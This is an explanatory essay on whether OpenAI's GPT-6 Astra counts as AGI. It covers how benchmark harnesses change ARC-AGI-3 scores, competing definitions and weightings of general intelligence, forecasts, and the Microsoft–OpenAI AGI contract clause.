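The society also warned against giving Astra credit for another system's work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had written the proof and Astra had translated it into a form a computer could check, so the proof itself was not evidence that Astra was AGI.

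The society's finding about definitions needs a small qualification. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". It attributes the phrase to OpenAI's charter, but the charter's definition is about economically valuable work. Even if Brockman had this phrase in mind, it doesn't provide a test. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she would ask which humans the phrase refers to, and what the systems are smarter at.

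### One model, two scores

Brockman's best evidence was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the set of video games without instructions. ARC Prize ran the model with two kinds of *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it remembers, and published a score for each.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. As a game goes on, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long conversations. The results also depended on how much reasoning Astra did:

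| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement.

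People can reasonably disagree about which of Astra's scores matters more. The people who played these games could remember their earlier moves without writing anything down, so the adapter arguably puts Astra in a position closer to theirs. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, where it has to work out for itself what is worth remembering, and Astra fell well short of that.

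Astra also isn't the only system to score highly with a helpful harness. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If clearing the games this way showed that a system was AGI, Huang could have announced AGI based on Claude Opus 5 running in Nvidia's harness.

### What Astra did, and what to call it

Some of the disagreement about Astra was over facts. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's stated rate of made-up answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1, whereas Astra had set a record on Epoch's index. More testing can settle disagreements like these, or at least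 explain them.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This prediction follows Chollet's rule about easy tasks, and Walsh would presumably change his mind if nobody found such things.

Johnson's objection was different. She did not think Astra had achieved AGI, because there was no stable definition or measurement to judge it against. By that reasoning, she would say the same of a real AGI, however good its test results, until someone settled the definition.

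ARC Prize and Brockman provide the clearest test of the agreement claim, because they hardly disagreed about Astra's performance. In OpenAI's launch post, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested and "a meaningful step change". His colleague Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Brockman looked at the same scores and thought we had reached AGI. He had also used Astra inside the company, so he may have known things ARC Prize did not, but he based his public case largely on abilities outsiders could see.

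Marcus agreed with Brockman more than one might expect. On launch day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. He was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had recommended for years. But he didn't know how well this would work outside the games, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

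When Huang made his announcement, Marcus was harsher. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying Huang was trying to take over "a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed to a bet he had made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, on whether AI could do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours and following a new film well enough to laugh in the right places.

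Forrester, a consultancy that thinks AGI has arrived, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped to write a definition of AGI as a match for a well-educated adult and then switched to a list of ten tasks that in places describes superintelligence. The accusation is only half right. Marcus published the list almost two years before Astra, so he didn't invent it to exclude the model. But three of the tasks call for a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery. Almost any well-educated adult would fail all three, so the list is too demanding to test for AGI as he first defined it, though it is a fair bet about AI progress.

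### Who had something to gain

Huang had the most obvious financial interest. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang mentioned in his post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called the Texas data centre that Crusoe built for OpenAI "the birthplace of AGI". Less than two weeks earlier, Huang had told investors that the milestone was senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

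Sceptics have interests too. Marcus has a reputation and a bet at stake, and ARC Prize designs tests that would matter less if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived. These interests don't show that anyone is wrong, but they make a verdict without a stated reason hard to use, because we can't tell how much of it is based on the machine and how much on the speaker's interests. Huang's post has this problem because it gives no argument, whereas we can check Chen's argument without knowing anything about Chen.

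The enthusiasts also had better access. Marcus complained that they had been able to try Astra before its release while sceptics had not. Sceptics sometimes had to use older models. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and described spending three hours supervising GPT-5.6 while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify.

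Investors have a reason to be accurate, because they lose money when they are wrong. On the first day of trading after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while shares in CoreWeave, a data-centre company closely tied to OpenAI, rose 15%. Luria attributed this to Astra putting OpenAI back in the lead, which is a judgement about competition between companies rather than about AGI.

Halperin thinks interest rates are a better guide. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should add about one point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year, real rates would be close to 10%, and they are far below that. He also cites a study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around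 major model releases. Halperin reads this as a sign of disappointment.

A fall in yields shows only that a release impressed investors less than they had expected, and they might have expected a great deal. Interest rates could also be the same whether people thought AGI had not arrived or thought, like Cowen, that it had arrived and would change the economy slowly. A survey that Halperin helped to run has the same limitation. Most respondents, from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth, and they could give that answer whether or not they thought AGI was already here.

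### The argument after the launch

People were no closer to agreement in the months that followed. A month after Astra's release, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that outside evaluators thought inflated scores and opaque testing were hiding how reliable the model was. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in December, but again with a provider adapter. The higher score could not settle which harness to use or whether success at these games was enough.

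OpenAI could have offered a result from GDPval, its benchmark that compares AI with professionals on tasks from real jobs. GDPval is much closer to the charter's definition of AGI, OpenAI's best known, than a set of video games is. But EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that the company had reported no GDPval result for Astra, so anyone judging the model by that definition lacked the most relevant score.

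## How far the verdict depends on the definition

By OpenAI's charter, whether a model counts as AGI depends on how well it does people's jobs, while by Chollet's definition it depends on how quickly the model learns an unfamiliar game. The same model can therefore be AGI by one definition and not by the other. Some critics conclude that no verdict on AGI is worth much until people agree on a definition. We can partly measure how much the choice of definition matters, and it matters far more in some cases than in others.

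### One claim, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones applied several definitions to a single claim: current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. The claim condenses an argument that was common from 2023 to 2025, and "current" refers to the systems of that period. The verdict depended on what each definition counts as the achievement:

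- If it is doing tasks better than people, the claim can pass, provided everyone accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough.
- If it is doing most paid work, the verdict stays open without evidence that AI can replace workers across the economy.
- If it is reaching the "Competent" level on Google DeepMind's scale, the claim fails, because the systems were only "Emerging".
- If it is matching an adult on a full range of psychological tests, the claim fails, largely because the systems had such poor long-term memory.
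- If it is learning new skills efficiently, the claim fails, because the best entry in a 2025 contest solved only 24% of a hidden set of ARC puzzles that people find easy.

Both the claim and the definition based on psychological tests compare AI with a well-educated adult. But a system that beats such an adult at forty tasks out of fifty has outperformed the adult on many tasks, and it can still fail the full range of tests because of one thing it can't do.

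Aguilera Briones wrote the claim, chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody else has tried the method. The evidence is also dated, because GPT-6 Astra has nearly saturated a later set of ARC tests. The particular verdicts therefore matter less than the demonstration that the verdict on the same machine can change with the definition.

People who use the same definition can still disagree about whether a system meets it. According to Planned Obsolescence, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met at least OpenAI's charter definition, and Cotra and others disputed this. That definition doesn't specify how much work counts as "most" or how independent a "highly autonomous" system has to be.

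It can also be unclear what counts as the system. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, finds that AI clearly doesn't meet a definition that requires us to prefer an AI to a human for almost any job. Some people reply that the models are already intelligent enough and only lack the right software around them. Todd answers that if nobody has built that software, we don't yet have AGI. ARC Prize and OpenAI faced a similar question when Astra's score depended on its harness.

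Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions cause some, but not all, of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive. They note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, and a perfect definition would not have made them agree.

### A title worth arguing over

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described *essentially contested concepts*, such as democracy and art, which people will always argue about even if they all understand them and know the facts. To explain them, he imagined a sport in which the championship goes to the team that plays best rather than the one that scores most. One team is the fastest and another the most accurate, so each team's supporters have good reasons to call their team the true champion.

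Gallie requires, roughly, that the word praise an achievement with several parts, which people can reasonably rank differently. The word's meaning must also be able to change with circumstances. Each side must know that others dispute its use of the word, but all sides must trace their use back to an original example they accept.

AGI meets most of these conditions. Companies want to claim the label, and general intelligence has many parts, which Brockman and Chollet rank differently. An example that everyone agrees on is harder to find. Everyone accepts that humans have general intelligence, but some people mean what humans can do and others mean how humans learn. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets every condition, and relies only on Gallie's prediction that more evidence about the machines won't by itself end the argument.

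AGI might instead be an ordinary ambiguous word, like "bank". The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested checking for this by banning the disputed word and seeing whether people still disagree. If Brockman and ARC Prize couldn't say "AGI", they would have little to argue about in Astra's test results. They might still disagree about whether Astra could learn a new job next week, but they could find out by giving it a new job to learn.

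If the dispute is only about a word, people could end it by agreeing on a definition. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Some astronomers still object, but the textbooks changed. No comparable body decides what "AGI" means, and far more money depends on that definition than on the definition of "planet".

### Which human, and which tasks?

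The usual definitions of AGI compare machines with people. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ in ability, education, culture and the tools they can use. There is also no standard list of tasks, no agreed way to combine the results, and no fixed limit on time or computing power. Majumdar therefore treats a system as an AGI only relative to a particular mix of tasks, scoring method and resource limit.

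The mix of tasks can decide the result. If *w* is the share of tasks that are written and the rest are visual, a system's average success rate is

*w* × (written success) + (1 − *w*) × (visual success).

Suppose a machine succeeds at 95% of written tasks and 40% of visual ones, while an educated adult succeeds at 80% of both. If 90% of the tasks are written, the machine averages 89.5% and beats the adult. If half are written, it averages 67.5% and does worse. Someone who works with documents and someone who repairs engines could therefore disagree about whether the machine is "human-level" without either making a mistake.

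Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as an AGI. This matters most for systems close to the threshold. If we replace 1% of the tasks, the average success rate can't change by more than one percentage point. The machine with 89.5% would still beat the adult's 80%, but one with 80.5% might not.

A slight change to *every* task is more worrying, since even the best models were inconsistent on the slightly altered questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

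Another of Majumdar's proofs shows that no computer program could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI. People can still test a particular machine on a particular set of tasks.

### Close to the cloud

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term has become less useful as AI has improved. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, she calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI could only do things like filter spam, people could use the term without saying which of these ideas they meant. Today's systems meet some definitions of AGI but fall well short of others.

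Toner's account resembles Irving's comparison with a drive to the Bay Area, but adds a reason why AI could meet different definitions at different times. If AI had progressed evenly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met them all at about the same time. Its abilities are instead very uneven, so it could meet one definition long before the next. Toner imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One means o3 with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness.

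Toner concludes that expecting to know AGI when we see it is "patently not working", because serious people announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 while others thought it was at least a decade away. This is good evidence that people disagree about systems that meet only some of the usual definitions, but weaker evidence that they would disagree about a later system that meets all of them.

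Toner recommends naming a specific milestone instead, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as people. These are clearer than "AGI", though people would still have to specify how adaptable the AI must be, and they could have some of the same arguments about "fully automated". Toner also suggests using "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, on the grounds that it is still distant enough for the word to be useful. By the same reasoning, the word will stop being useful as AI approaches that level.

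### Sixty-nine years

A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and her colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, shows how much wording can affect a forecast. They asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The median date by which respondents saw an even chance of this happening was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

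An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date given for every occupation should be no later than the date given for every task, but it was 69 years later.

Sarma and colleagues say the date is later because it requires economic deployment as well as ability. But Grace and her colleagues told both groups to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. A likelier explanation is that "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and nursery teachers, whereas "every task" is abstract. The survey also first asked the group given the occupations question about particular jobs, including one that its members expected to be among the last machines could take over.

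Sarma and colleagues report that the way a question is asked can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. One way is to name a year and ask for the probability, and another is to name a probability and ask for the year.

The dates are now of historical interest. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described this as the most recent large survey of experts, but the researchers surveyed had answered before AI won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad or proved a famous conjecture. The survey a year before it had given much later dates, 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. The effect of the wording is less likely to have disappeared, because it came from how people understood the questions rather than what they knew about AI.

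### Similar dates for different things

Several prominent forecasts from late 2026 seem to agree that AGI is a year or three away, but they are about different events.

Shane Legg, who proposed the term AGI to Goertzel, forecasts "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive things we would typically expect of a person. He provisionally gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). His fellow DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists. As a test, he has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) reports that he expects AGI within two to three years.

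The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 was about something else again, an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers.

A machine that could do any ordinary office job but never had an original idea would meet Legg's definition of AGI but not Hassabis's. A machine that was brilliant at AI research but couldn't follow a film would meet only the AI Futures Project's definition. So if one of their forecasts comes true, that doesn't confirm the other two.

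Still, the dates are close together. As in the earlier example of a rising scale, fast progress shortens the time between meeting one definition and meeting the next. The choice of definition matters less to someone who only wants to know whether AI will change greatly by 2029 than to someone who must decide whether a particular event has happened.

### Levels in place of a line

Some researchers have tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a measurement. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Legg helped to write, grades performance by comparing a system with skilled adults. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means at least the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" means at least the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everybody. The paper treats breadth and autonomy, or how far people let a system act alone, as separate dimensions.

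Aguilera Briones notes that "Competent AGI" is the level closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI. A system reaches it by being Competent at most of a wide range of tasks, but the scale doesn't define "most". A system that matches the median skilled adult on 75 tasks out of 100 is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but still only Emerging if it means at least 80%.

The levels do narrow the disagreement. Two people who argue about whether this system is Competent or Emerging can agree on the figure of 75 and see that they differ only over the pass mark.

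### Ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went further and scored models out of 100%, where 100% means AGI. They define an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. To test for this, they adapted the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from it, made each worth 10%, and divided each into narrower skills.

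| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
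| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The test of long-term storage includes asking a model to name someone it met yesterday, or to give the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. Both models scored zero. Their developers could compensate for this by giving a model a very long text or letting it search its old files, but Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds hide the weakness.

People mark the tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the exact questions. It also means two careful graders can reach different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

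In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is therefore a 2025 model's score and is little evidence of how Astra or Fable 5.2 would score.

### What the weights decide

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Changing the weights changes GPT-5's total score considerably, even if its marks on each ability stay the same. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count for 25% each, and the other seven abilities share the remaining 25%, GPT-5 scores 82.5%. If the three kinds of memory count for 25% each instead, it scores 37.5%.

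The smaller weights within each ability are also debatable. Planning is worth 1% of the total, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, though an employer would probably care more about planning.

Leaving an ability out gives it a weight of zero. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from an earlier version of the psychological theory and classes six of them, including smell, touch and coordination, as physical or sensory. Hendrycks and colleagues left these six out because they wanted to measure the mind, not the body. If they had included them with equal weight and GPT-5 had scored zero on each, its total would have been about 36%.

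None of these choices changes the verdict on GPT-5, however. It got full marks for only two abilities, so it can't reach 100% if any of the others has any weight. The weights affect how far it seems from AGI, but they could change the verdict only if the pass mark were lower. With a pass mark of 80%, for example, GPT-5 would count as an AGI under the weights that favour knowledge but not under equal weights.

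A lower pass mark could be justified, because 100% is stricter than the written definition. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in everything they test. Most well-educated adults would probably fall short, and a blind professor would lose most of the marks for vision.

The method of averaging matters even more than the weights. An ordinary average lets brilliant mathematics make up for having no memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that make this progressively harder. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the average is

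((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest scores count for more. At 0 it gives the geometric mean (multiply the *n* scores and take the *n*th root), and at −1 the harmonic mean. On an earlier set of marks, GPT-5 scores 58%, 16% and 0% under these three rules. Fourati prefers to average the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24%.

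The 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handled GPT-5's zero for memory storage. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so he replaced it with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1% instead, the result would have been about 39%. Fourati defends the 24% partly because it is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. But a different range for *p* could have produced almost any figure between 0% and 58%, so a rough match with one other test is weak support.

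These rules reflect a disagreement about whether one ability can make up for the lack of another. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new long-term memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on an intelligence test two years later, and few people would say that he had no general intelligence. But he couldn't live independently, and an employer would have had the same trouble with him as with a model that forgets every conversation. A strict average is more useful for deciding whether a machine could do a job than for deciding whether it is intelligent.

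### A contract that hung on the word

OpenAI and Microsoft had a more practical reason to settle on a definition. When they became partners in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so someone would eventually have to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows what happened next through the companies' own statements.

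OpenAI's charter defined AGI by economically valuable work but gave no test for it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes the company's later explanation that its nonprofit board would decide whether a system qualified. Microsoft's licences would not cover any system the board judged to be AGI, so OpenAI could deny Microsoft rights to a system by applying a vague term.

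In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI, but it has little to do with intelligence. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone has also earned billions. The test is also less exact than it seems, since people can disagree about whether a system is *able* to earn money it hasn't yet earned.

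OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products, including those made after AGI, would last through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

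Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that nobody outside knew how the panel would work or what definition it would use. As far as the public could tell, the companies had adopted something close to the recognition criterion. They improved on it by giving particular people the authority to decide and setting dates in case those people never did.

The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. In April, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

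The April statement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and Brockman said in September that no contractual trigger depended on the term, which supports that inference. The companies didn't explain the change and may have had other reasons for it, since Microsoft gave up exclusivity in the same deal. But they had better access to the models than almost anyone and billions of dollars at stake, and they chose calendar dates after trying a board, a profit figure and a panel.

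### Questions that somebody has to resolve

Forecasters are trying to predict the date AGI will arrive, so they can't use a date in place of a verdict on whether it has arrived. On Metaculus, they instead define AGI as a list of tests.

The easier of the site's two best-known questions is about the first "weakly general" AI (Metaculus, 2023). To qualify, a single system must pass several tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy. It has to pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, do well on Winograd schemas and the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

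Matthew Barnett (2020) wrote the harder question, about the first "general" AI. According to the copy on the prediction site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio. It must also answer questions in many academic subjects, write difficult programs and direct a robot to assemble a model car. This time, the tasks need only be ones that "at least some humans" can do.

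In October 2025, forecasters expected the weaker system in August 2027 and the stronger one in October 2033, so the choice of list changed the expected date by about six years. By late 2026, the Metaculus estimate for the stronger system was April 2030, and the question was still open.

Clear wording makes the answer easier to judge, but it doesn't guarantee that the question is about the right thing. A system might do every office job in the world and still leave the harder question unresolved because nobody had asked it to build the car that question requires. The wording can also become outdated. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, and the easier question limits how many SAT papers the system may have seen in training, which is very hard to check for a model trained on much of the internet.

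A definition can also be too weak, so that a system meets it without being AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny market, traders put a 76% chance on the Metaculus question resolving because of a system that isn't really AGI. The market's creator will settle it by whether they feel comfortable calling that system AGI, so even this bet about a written definition depends on someone recognising AGI when they see it.

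### Verdicts that survive every definition

People who expect to recognise AGI can fairly reply that they don't have to choose a definition if a system meets every reasonable one. Philosophers who study vague words use a similar rule, called *supervaluation*. People disagree about how much hair a man can have and still be bald, but a man with no hair is bald wherever they draw the line. Goertzel's dog and rock are clear cases for the same reason.

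We can apply the rule to AGI using four definitions and three systems: Deep Blue, GPT-6 Astra and an imaginary one. The imaginary system sees, hears and remembers as well as any adult, learns any office or manual job as quickly as a person, and then does it better than specialists.

| Definition | Deep Blue | GPT-6 Astra | Imaginary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats an educated adult at many cognitive tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
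| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | No | Not shown | Yes |
| Scores 100% on the ten abilities | No | No published score | Yes |
| Learns new skills as efficiently as people | No | Not shown | Yes |
| **Verdict under every definition** | **Not AGI** | **None** | **AGI** |

Two of the three verdicts, that Deep Blue wasn't AGI and that the imaginary system would be, don't depend on settling what AGI means. This supports what Sequoia's researchers said about their definitions, at least for a machine as advanced as the imaginary one.

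Astra meets the most lenient definition, and nobody has shown that it meets the other three, so neither "AGI" nor "not AGI" is established under all four. The table also shows what evidence would help. OpenAI could publish a GDPval result, somebody could score the model on the ten abilities, and ARC Prize could test whether it still does well in unfamiliar settings with the standard harness. If Astra passed all three tests, people could call it AGI without agreeing on a definition, but if it failed them all, they would still have to decide whether the lenient definition was reasonable.

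The rule depends heavily on which definitions we include, because adding a definition can only reduce the number of safe verdicts. If we include Toner's third person, who wants a machine that works exactly like a human brain, even the imaginary system might not qualify. If we leave out the most lenient definition, it becomes much easier to say that today's systems are not AGI. People who disagree about AGI will often disagree, for the same reasons, about which definitions are reasonable.

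The rule is also slow, since a system has to meet the strictest reasonable definition before anyone can safely call it AGI. That suits a historian or a judge in a contract dispute, for whom a wrong announcement is worse than a late one. Someone responsible for safety might sensibly start taking precautions as soon as a system meets *any* reasonable definition. By that rule, the first row of the table would already justify precautions.
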